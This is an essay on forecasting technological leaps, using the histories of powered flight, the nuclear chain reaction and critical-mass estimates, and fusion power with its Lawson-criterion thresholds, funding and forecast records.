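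Langley was right that people would fly, and the first flight came about six years after his article. He was wrong about his own machine, and the aerial highway he predicted took decades to open. His model did demonstrate powered flight, but it carried no pilot and flew in conditions he could choose, so it left the problems of control and full-sized construction unsolved. The historian Tom Crouch told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *The Aerodrome Fraud*, that Langley's belief in flight and his flying models encouraged the Wrights when they were deciding whether to start.

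Chanute's forecast was more useful because he split the problem up. He listed ten difficulties, including the engine, the wing surfaces, balance, steering and landing, and said how far experimenters had got with each. He called balance the most important and difficult of those that remained, because almost every practical failure had come from a lack of it. He later argued that it would be premature to add an engine to a full-sized machine before solving balance, which is what Langley spent his grant doing.

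Chanute identified the bottleneck correctly, but it was not solved the way he hoped, with a machine that balanced itself. Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. In *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, Wright and Wright (1908) explain that they rejected that method because a pilot can shift only so much weight, and only so far, while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings. They twisted the wings instead, so that the wind supplied a correcting force that grew with the disturbance. This was also a scaling argument, but they used it to choose between designs.

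### What the Wrights measured

In 1901 Wilbur Wright made two forecasts about flight, a poor one out of disappointment and a much better one based on an analysis of the problem's parts. That summer the brothers' new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur recalled telling Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and added that he had avoided predictions ever since. But a few weeks after that summer, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he told an audience of engineers that balance and steering were the one remaining obstacle, and that once someone solved them, the age of flying machines would have arrived.

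Even the better forecast left out the problem of unreliable data. The Wright brothers had designed their wings from published tables of air pressure, which they came to suspect were wrong. Authorities differed by 50% on even the simplest quantity, the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat surface. So the brothers built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees.

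The Wrights doubted one of their results because it contradicted all earlier measurements: the wind seemed to press harder on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45. To check, they made a weathervane with two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each met the wind at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into the wind. If a gust turned the plates to 39 and 41 degrees, the new figures implied that the pressure would be greater on the plate at 39. The vane should then swing further away from the wind and settle with its plates at about 30 and 50 degrees, and it did so when they tested it.

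The 1902 glider confirmed the tables, and some of its glides covered more than 600 feet. By then the brothers had added movable rudders that worked together with the wing twisting, because twisting the wings alone had sometimes turned the glider the wrong way. By the end of the year, Wilbur had cut his estimate of the time until powered flight from fifty years to about one. On 29 December 1902 he wrote to a friend that they planned a larger machine for the next year and that, if all went well, "the next step will be to apply a motor".

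They still needed a propeller. Shipbuilders had used screw propellers for a century but had only rules of thumb to design them by. The Wrights treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, which let them use their own tables, though the theory took them months of argument. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. With a 12-horsepower engine, that comes to

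12 × 0.66 ≈ 7.9 useful horsepower

Propellers like Langley's would have delivered about 5.9 horsepower, so a builder using them would have needed a 16-horsepower engine to do the same work.

The Wrights' first design allowed for 600 pounds, including the pilot and an eight-horsepower engine. The finished engine gave more power than they expected, which let them add 150 pounds to strengthen the wings and other parts. They knew roughly how much lift and thrust the machine would have before they flew it. The brothers wrote their account after they had succeeded, which may have made their progress look more direct than it was. But Wilbur wrote his letter before the flight, and after visiting their camp in November 1903, Chanute also called their attempt the most promising anyone had made.

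The Wrights spent less than $1,000 in cash on the whole effort, or under $2,000 counting their own labour, according to Kelly (1955), *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*. Langley had spent at least 25 times as much, so budget size would have been a poor guide to who was close to powered flight.

### Was flight a leap?

On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four powered flights. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a 20-mile-an-hour wind. The brothers had stayed up for more than a minute in their glider that autumn, so the powered flights did not beat their own record for time in the air, and the distance was only a modest advance on their glides. But for the first time, a machine had carried a man into the air under its own power and landed safely. Because that is a yes-or-no achievement, there is no earlier trend from which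 to measure a leap.

Wilbur Wright flew the first full circle in September 1904, and in October 1905 he covered 24 miles in 38 minutes. The record distance for powered flight had grown about 150-fold in under two years, which looks more like the start of a fast new trend than a single jump.

Hardly anyone noticed the Wrights' flights. The brothers invited reporters to a field near Dayton in 1904, but the engine ran badly and the machine made only a short hop. Kelly later asked a Dayton city editor why his newspaper had ignored the flights that followed, even though passengers on passing trams came to the office to ask about them. "We just didn't believe it," he replied. Kelly thinks that Newcomb's articles were partly responsible. Few people read them, but editors did, and editors who were convinced that flight was impossible would not publish reports of it.

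Other experimenters were better informed but not overwhelmed. *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* reports how a French rival, Ferdinand Ferber, reacted after receiving the details early in 1904. He judged the flights less wonderful than people were saying, though still "a new fact", and calculated that he had six months to catch up before the Wrights flew again. People who began paying attention only in 1908, when the brothers resumed flying, saw the results of several years of steady improvement all at once.

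Speed records also rose mostly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one leap of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, the Fairey Delta 2's record of 1956. The British jet reached 1,132 miles an hour and, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, beat the previous year's record by more than 300. Progress then ran about eight times faster than before, at 129 miles an hour per year, until 1965. The series isn't evidence about the invention itself, but it shows that a new capability can improve fairly steadily for half a century.

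### Newcomb's second denial

By September 1908 Newcomb accepted that people could fly, but he now denied that flight would matter much. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, summarises his new article. He argued that an aeroplane's carrying power depended on its wing area, so a useful load would require wings too large to manage, and that an aeroplane could not stop in mid-air for repairs. An airship could, but it would have to be at least half a mile long to compete with ocean steamships. For war, he ruled out aeroplanes and thought airships were good for little except reconnaissance. He expected the remaining uses of airships to be "few and unimportant".

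His conclusion was now about deployment rather than capability, but he had again left out speed. Faster aircraft can carry more per square foot of wing and make more trips. Chanute, on the other side of the debate, made a similar mistake. In a paper he presented two weeks after the first powered flight, he predicted that aeroplanes would be fast and useful for sport but would never be commercial carriers, partly because weight grows with the cube of size. He allowed for speed but thought it would not help enough.

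Newcomb gave no date, so whether he was right depends on how far ahead he was looking. He was right about commerce for the next ten years, since aeroplanes took almost no traffic from ships or railways. He was wrong about war well within that time, because armies used aeroplanes to bomb cities during the First World War. Alcock and Brown's Atlantic crossing in 1919 undermined the rest of his forecast, although the liners kept most of their passengers until the 1950s. He was right that airships would not displace steamships, but in 1903 he had thought airships more promising than aeroplanes. Newcomb did add that his forecast assumed existing knowledge, and that a much stronger alloy or control over gravity might overturn it, but aeroplanes became important in war and commerce without either.

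## The nuclear chain reaction and the argument from a threshold

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience in Leicester that anyone expecting a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History quotes the remark from the next day's *Times*. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Writers often cite Rutherford as an expert who wrongly denied a leap. They often credit the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same autumn, with correctly predicting it.

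Rutherford was discussing experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons enter a nucleus. The accelerator also has to supply a new proton for every reaction. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) describes the remark as perfectly reasonable in that context. But Szilard's edited memoirs also quote Rutherford as saying that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. Like Newcomb, he drew a conclusion about all methods from good evidence against one.

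Szilard read about the speech in London. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing a street when he realised that an element which absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Each reaction would supply the neutrons for the next, so no machine would have to produce them.

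### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Fission is the splitting of a nucleus, which nobody had recognised in 1933, but the arithmetic is the same for any reaction that neutrons pass on. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, then

fissions in generation n = 1,000 × kⁿ

| Generation | k = 0.99 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
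| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | about 21 million |
| 5,000 | effectively none | about 4 × 10²⁴ |

With k at 0.99, the reaction dies out after about 100,000 total fissions. With k at 1.01, the formula eventually gives more fissions than there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium, so something must stop the reaction first. In a bomb, the reaction stops when the bomb blows itself apart, and in a reactor, operators bring k back down by inserting material that absorbs neutrons.

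The value k = 1 is therefore a threshold, and adding more material can push a reaction across it. Fission produces neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape only through its surface, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. This is the same square-cube law that Newcomb had used to argue against large aircraft. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1.

### Five years without an element

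Szilard worked out much of this in 1934. His draft patent application, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, derives a critical thickness from the distance a neutron travels between collisions and the number of collisions needed to produce a new neutron. He wrote that one could produce an explosion above that thickness. He had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

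Szilard lacked an element that behaved as the argument required. His first candidate was beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that its nucleus could break up and release a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Szilard then proposed testing all ninety-two elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to do it, but Weizmann couldn't raise the money. In 1938 Szilard spent two weeks on experiments with indium, which was also unsuitable. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

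That same month, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Germany that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested fission in 1934 without proving it, and few people paid attention.

In January 1939 Szilard heard that uranium nuclei could be split. He reasoned that the fragments would be too heavy for their charge and should shed neutrons, and he cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. By then the idea no longer took unusual foresight. Ord reports that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week. Fermi put the chance that it would work at 10%, and Isidor Rabi replied that this was not remote if it meant they might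 die of it.

Szilard could now test these opinions by experiment. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and put it in a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons. He and Walter Zinn aimed these at uranium and looked for fast neutrons, which could only have come from fission. They found them in a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939. According to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Joliot-Curie's group soon published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission, compared with the modern value of about 2.5. Both numbers are well above 1, so the error didn't affect the conclusion that a chain reaction was possible.

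### A forecast or a lucky guess

In 1933, Szilard reasoned that if an element emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, a large enough amount of it would sustain a chain reaction. This reasoning was sound, but he was guessing that such an element existed and had very little reason to think so.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues on his blog Restricted Data that dismissing Szilard before 1939 would have been reasonable. The patent relies on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons bound together, and one of its main examples is a chain that would not grow. The beryllium reaction absorbs energy instead of releasing it. The original application named uranium, but only as an example of an unstable element that emits alpha particles, which is not what makes it suitable for a chain reaction. Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard's patents, replies that the masses published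 at the time implied that the beryllium reaction would release energy. He adds that Szilard would have found the neutrons from fission if he had tested uranium himself.

Dannen's points show that Szilard was not a crank, but they don't show that his forecast was justified. A reasonable person in 1934 could have given his idea a low probability and still paid for the £2,000 search, because the possible consequences were so large. Szilard's main advantage was knowing which quantity to measure when fission was discovered. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, credits him with predicting a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but finds that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

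Popular versions of the story tend to leave out the patent Szilard abandoned and the chemical elements he wrongly thought would work. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, written for the debate about AI, goes from the street crossing to Fermi's 10% estimate in a few sentences. Fermi gave that estimate after the discovery of fission, but a reader could easily think he was judging the idea as it stood in 1933.

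### The critical mass on paper

By early 1940 there were good arguments that a uranium bomb would fail even if a chain reaction was possible. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split a nucleus, but each neutron then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach another nucleus, so the heat would burst the bomb before it released much more energy than an ordinary explosive.

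Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, accepted these arguments but saw that the arguments did not apply to nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they reasoned that almost every collision with a fast neutron would split a nucleus, so the reaction would grow nearly threefold every four billionths of a second. Using a figure of 2.3 neutrons per fission from two experiments, they calculated that the critical radius was 0.8 times the distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They put that distance at 2.6 centimetres and the density of the metal at 15 grams per cubic centimetre.

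critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

critical mass = 4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 g

*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value of the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Their main error was in the fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (Pearson, 2024) describes their cross-section value as a conjecture, and *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) puts it at twenty times the figure known in 1940. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a roughly fourfold error in the radius was enough to make the mass estimate far too low.

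Yet *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (Reed, 2024) still calls the analysis "fundamentally sound", because the cross-section affects how big the bomb must be, but not whether it is possible. A pure material that emits enough neutrons per fission has some critical mass, whatever its cross-section. Frisch and Peierls also told the government that the critical size was their one uncertain quantity, and that they could determine it with a small sample of separated uranium.

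The error led them to greatly underestimate how long it would take to separate enough uranium for a bomb. They estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb in ten days. At that rate, 46 kilograms would take 460 days.

Their memorandum was much closer to a complete discontinuity claim than anything Szilard had written in 1934. It predicted that one bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, and it explained why. The first bombs released about 20 times that. The memorandum gave no firm date, but it suggested that separating the uranium might take only several months in the best case, which was far too optimistic.

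### From the Chicago pile to the bomb

Nobody had yet sustained a chain reaction. Fermi and Szilard had first tried uranium and water, but the water absorbed too many neutrons. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite would slow the neutrons while absorbing fewer of them. The Nuclear Museum credits him with helping to identify boron in commercial graphite as a harmful impurity. On 2 December 1942 a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, according to a plaque quoted in Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*.

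By then the American government had decided to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who ran the country's wartime research, forecast in late 1942 that production would cost $400 million and start around the end of 1944. The project cost about $2 billion, five times his forecast, but the first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, only six or seven months later than he had predicted. Wellerstein calls the accuracy of the date something of a coincidence, because the project did not follow the route Bush had expected.

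### The leap as measured

The atomic bomb is one of the ten large leaps in AI Impacts' list. In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, as Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier exponential rate. Fitting a straight line, or an exponential that ignores early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years, so the choice of curve matters much less here than it did for the *Great Eastern*.

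There was no clear leap in the cost of explosive energy. AI Impacts gives these estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, production cost only | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |

This evidence is weak. The figures for chemical explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb, and without a long series of earlier prices, we can't calculate how many years ahead of the trend the first atomic bombs were. But the available figures don't suggest that those bombs were a bargain.

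Energy per dollar also doesn't capture part of the weapon's importance, which was that a single aircraft could now do the work of a whole bombing campaign. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano estimates that atomic bombing was about as cheap per death as firebombing during the war, even including development costs, and about ten times cheaper by 1950. Several commenters point out that the early arsenal was small and depended on slow bombers that fighters might have shot down. Although the capability arrived in a single day in 1945, deployment took several more years.

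### The threshold and the money

The leap in explosive power came right after a huge increase in spending, so the money may have caused it. According to Ord, the United States spent $15 million on nuclear research in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak the project employed a thousandth of the population. All five major powers had atomic programmes during the war, but the United States was the only one to spend on this scale and the only one to finish a bomb before the war ended.

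The money largely explains the date, but it has almost no effect on the size of the leap. Suppose the United States had continued at its early rate of $5 million a year. Spending the same total would have taken about 360 years, and the formula for years ahead subtracts any delay:

7,000 − 360 = 6,640 years ahead

The size of the leap comes from the physics of nuclear reactions. Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) compares the energy stored in different materials, and by its figures a kilogram of uranium stores more than 17 million times as much as a kilogram of TNT. No material falls in between, because chemical and nuclear reactions draw on different forces. But an energy gap alone doesn't guarantee a leap, since a new technology can at first be only slightly better than the old one, as jet-propelled cars were. Grace argues that nuclear weapons could not start out only slightly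 better, because below the critical mass they do not explode at all.

A commenter objects that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing a later American one equal to only 10 tons of TNT. The 1940 memorandum supports the objection, since its slow-neutron bomb would have been no better than ordinary explosives. But a bomb with a small total yield can still be very powerful for its weight. Frisch and Peierls thought a one-kilogram uranium bomb would release about 500 times less energy than a five-kilogram one. That still equals something like ten tons of dynamite, which is ten thousand times the weight of the uranium. And nobody had much reason to build the slow-neutron version, which would have used scarce uranium for an explosion that TNT could produce.

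The threshold also helps to explain the spending, because a government could not buy a small, cheap bomb first and improve it later. Grace suggests that atomic bombs might have been cheaper than older weapons for the same explosive power if they had been developed more slowly, but that the United States, because of the war, kept paying for speed until the costs were about equal. If so, this would explain why explosive power per unit of weight jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress, with no clear gain in power per dollar.

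## Fusion power and the argument from known physics

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei into heavier ones. In the 1950s a forecast of fusion power looked much safer than Szilard's guess about a chain reaction had looked in 1933, because physicists already knew which nuclei would fuse and how much energy they would release. The Sun showed that fusion was possible, and the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, showed that people could start the reaction too. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions that a useful reactor would have to meet. That August, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades.

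Physicists understood the fusion reaction, but neither the Sun nor the hydrogen bomb showed them how to keep the fuel hot in a reactor. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, and a bomb only has to hold it together for an instant. Nobody could yet calculate how the fuel would behave in a reactor.

### The threshold that Lawson calculated

The easiest fusion reaction to start is between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine, magnetic fields hold the plasma in place. They also hold the helium nuclei, which help keep the plasma hot, but the neutrons have no charge and fly out.

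A steady plasma must gain heat as fast as it loses it, and the threshold follows from that, as Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain. Let n be the density of nuclei, T the temperature, and τ the energy confinement time, meaning how long the plasma takes to lose as much heat as it contains. R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy from one reaction. The energy gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power supplied from outside. If we leave out the heat lost as radiation, then for each cubic metre of plasma

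fusion power = ¼ × n² × R × E

heat gained = fusion power × (1/5 + 1/Q)

heat lost = 3 × n × T ÷ τ

Setting the heat gained equal to the heat lost, and multiplying both sides by T, gives

n × T × τ = 12 × T² ÷ (R × E × (1/5 + 1/Q))

The left-hand side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. At a given temperature, each value of Q requires a particular triple product. When Q is 1, the last bracket equals 1.2. At ignition the plasma heats itself and needs no outside heating, so 1/Q falls to zero and the bracket equals 0.2. Ignition therefore takes about six times the triple product that a gain of 1 does. With radiation included, Wurzel and Hsu put the minimum at 4.6 × 10²⁰ for a gain of 1 and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition, both at about 160 million degrees. (The units are kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre.)

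The Lawson criterion usually means the temperature and the product of density and confinement time that a plasma needs for ignition. Lawson himself asked what would make a reactor useful, and his answer was a gain of 2.

Adding uranium can push a fission reaction past its threshold, but fusion needs heat, density and confinement all at once. Lawson's calculation did not cover how to confine the plasma, which turned out to be the hard part. In 1982 researchers found that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power passes a certain level. Physicists could not reliably predict that level until 2026, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026).

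Laser fusion, which crushes a small fuel capsule instead of holding a plasma with magnets, had a similar problem. About sixty years ago, John Nuckolls of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million, as the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls's estimate was 2,000 times too low, and Livermore spent decades building larger lasers. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was 77 times too low, but a wartime government could make up that difference in a few years.

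### Gain in the plasma, in the plant and in money

Q counts only the energy that goes into heating the fuel. A power station must also turn its heat into electricity and use some of that electricity to run itself. Wurzel and Hsu define the gain of the whole plant as the electricity it sells divided by the electricity it uses:

plant gain = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

Here a is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity, about 0.4 with steam turbines, and b is the share of the plant's own electricity that reaches the fuel as heat. The typical values given for b are 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers.

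| | Magnetic | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Q at which a plant powers itself but has nothing to sell | about 2.6 | 24 |
| Q that practical power probably needs | about 20 | about 100 |
| Best Q so far | 0.63 (1997) | 4.13 (2025) |

A fusion plant that sells electricity can still lose money. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026), the physicist John Holdren points out that cheap fuel doesn't make power cheap. Fission fuel is cheap too, but fission power is expensive mostly because of the cost of building and maintaining the plant. Fusion neutrons would also weaken the reactor's metal parts and make most of them radioactive, so operators might have to replace them often. And because tritium hardly exists in nature, each plant would have to make its own from lithium.

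### Early forecasts and the old joke

Bhabha's 20-year deadline passed in 1975. In 1976 the best tokamak's triple product was still about 140 times too small for a gain of 1. The 30% allowance that Mullins gave to other forecasts would have extended Bhabha's deadline only to 1981. Bhabha predicted a method of releasing energy, not power stations, but if the test is a gain above 1, it was met in 2022, 47 years after his deadline.

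Some scientists thought they had already found the method in January 1958, when Britain announced results from ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine at Harwell. ZETA was giving off neutrons, and John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma. In May the scientists withdrew the claim. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a few nuclei into others, which produces neutrons but cannot lead to useful power. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, ZETA's plasma reached about a million degrees, and its triple product was half a million times too small for a gain of 1.

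Later forecasts gave rise to a joke that fusion is always thirty years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi tested it in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), using 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022. They recorded how far away each publication put fusion, treating first power on the grid separately from the first commercial plant, and fitted curves to the results. By their estimates, the predicted wait for first power was 19.3 years three decades ago, then 28.3, then 27.8, and is now 17.8. They conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

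Adding each distance to its year gives the date that people were expecting. The years below take 2022, the last year covered, as "now".

| Year | Years to first fusion power, on the fitted curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The expected date slipped by almost 29 years in the first two decades and then stopped moving. That stability is an improvement, but it isn't acceleration, which would bring the date closer.

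Even this may read too much into the data. The four distances are points on a fitted curve, not averages of what people said, and the 1992 figure is poorly supported because the review contains only one estimate for first power from before 2000. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke, including one from a book that mentioned it to dispel it. Takeda and colleagues defend counting these by arguing that authors who repeat a number probably share the sentiment, but someone who says that fusion is "always" fifty years away is usually complaining about forecasts rather than making one. Another entry is a statement that most companies expect no fusion power on any grid until the 2030s at the earliest, which the review records as a forecast of eight years.

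Straight lines fitted to the data explain only 7% or 8% of the variation, which could easily be chance. Curves explain 34% for first power and 45% for commercial plants, and both fits are statistically significant by the usual test. One sentence in the paper swaps the slopes of the two straight lines, though the next gives them correctly. Takeda has a stake in the subject because he co-founded a fusion company, as he told Gizmodo.

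A few of the entries are specific enough to score. In 1989 a US government committee chaired by Holdren predicted that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later, which has held up so far. A statement in 2000 that first power was at least 25 years away has also held up. But a history published in 2005 gave 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, and none was running by then. A 2016 article said commercial fusion electricity was "probably still 10 years away", and no plant is selling any. The forecasts that held up gave only an earliest date, so delays can't prove them wrong.

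### Progress towards the threshold

While the dates slipped, the machines improved enormously. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, list the results of experiments since the 1950s, including these:

| Machine | Year | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA (Britain) | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Alcator C (United States) | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
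| TFTR (United States) | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product grew almost 900,000-fold in 38 years, doubling about every two years on average. Between 1969 and 1984 it doubled about every 14 months. Someone extending that trend in 1984 would have expected a tokamak to reach the minimum for ignition in about 1990. Instead the doubling time lengthened to four years, and no tokamak has beaten the 1995 record. The slowdown came when the triple product was only a factor of four below that minimum.

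The triple product is also an imperfect measure. TFTR set its record partly by heating its plasma to about 500 million degrees, well above the range in which extra heat increases gain, and the record run had a Q of only 0.16. Two years later, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached 0.63, the highest Q for magnetic fusion.

Laser fusion crossed the threshold first, at Livermore's National Ignition Facility. The facility's 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outer layer of a fuel capsule, and the rest of the capsule collapses inwards. If the centre gets hot and dense enough, it ignites, and the burn spreads through the colder fuel around it.

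The gain from these experiments was about 0.008 in September 2013 and 0.09 in February 2021. In August 2021 the burn began to spread, and the gain reached 0.69. On an exponential trend, that step was about 6 years ahead of schedule, too little for AI Impacts to record as a leap. On a straight line it was more than 50. In December 2022 an experiment gave a gain of 1.5, the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. The record rose to about 2.4 in 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025. By May 2026 the facility had achieved ignition at least ten times, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*

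The argument from known physics was right that the threshold existed and that people could cross it, but crossing it produced no power for sale. The experiment of December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, while the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wrights first flew, for an experiment that releases as much fusion energy as the electricity it draws. The 2022 experiment fell short of that standard by a factor of about 134, and the 2025 record by a factor of about 50.

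Holdren uses a stricter test, in which the electricity an experiment could generate must match the electricity it uses. He estimates that the 2025 laser record fell short by a factor of about 80 and JET's 2023 experiments by a factor of about 70. He therefore describes breakeven as unsolved after seventy years. Livermore can still truthfully say it passed breakeven in 2022, because it counts only the laser light that reaches the target as input.

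The laser facility is even further from being a power station in other respects. It exists to provide data for national security experiments, and it fires at most about two shots a day, whereas Holdren thinks a power plant would need around ten a second. He recalls fuel capsules costing about $10,000 each. The record shot would have yielded at most 5 megajoules of electricity, or 1.4 kilowatt-hours, so the capsule alone would have cost more than $7,000 per kilowatt-hour. Holdren says a capsule would have to cost no more than a few cents.

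The atomic bomb needed no comparable second stage, because crossing the threshold produced the explosion its builders wanted. A fusion company's customers want cheap, steady electricity, which depends on many other parts of the plant.

### The money that never came

Fusion researchers often blame the missed dates on a lack of money. Their best evidence is a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which tied its dates to budgets. With as much money as the programme could usefully spend, a demonstration power plant would run in 1990. Smaller budgets moved the date to 1993, 1998 or 2005, and on the lowest budget the planners thought one might never be built. American spending later fell below even that level.

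Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history the field "was funded at a sub-critical level". Funding rose sharply during the oil crisis of the 1970s, budgets collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and the American programme stagnated for twenty years. Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of a fusion company, told Gizmodo that many colleagues left for other fields when funding was low and never came back.

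The record gives this explanation some support. Growth in the triple product slowed and then stopped roughly when Paz-Soldan says it did, and the planners were right that low budgets would not produce a plant. But nobody spent what the faster schedules required, so the dates in those schedules are untested and can't count as correct forecasts. The planners also wrote six years before the discovery of the better state of confinement, so they could not have known how large or expensive a reactor would have to be. Bhabha, unlike the planners, did not make his forecast conditional on funding.

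The National Ignition Facility shows how long a project can take even after it is funded. Between 2013 and December 2022, the energy its laser delivered rose only from about 1.8 to 2.0 megajoules, but the gain rose nearly 200-fold, mainly because the researchers learned to use the laser better. More money might have sped up that learning, but probably not in proportion.

Forecasting a date for fusion power also means forecasting its research budget. If governments had a long habit of cutting fusion research whenever oil became cheap, a forecaster should have allowed for those cuts.

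### The position in late 2026

Private investors are now running a version of the experiment the 1976 planners wanted. Fusion companies raised a record $4.5 billion in a year, bringing their total to $14.2 billion, according to a trade association survey reported in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026). The association's chief executive says agreements to buy fusion power show that commercial fusion is "on the horizon". The agreements show demand, but customers can sign them before anyone knows whether the machines will work.

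Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised $4 billion of the total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). It is building a tokamak called SPARC, which uses much stronger magnets than earlier machines of its size. The company predicts that SPARC will produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power with a gain above 10, and promises that its first power plant, ARC, will supply the grid in the early 2030s.

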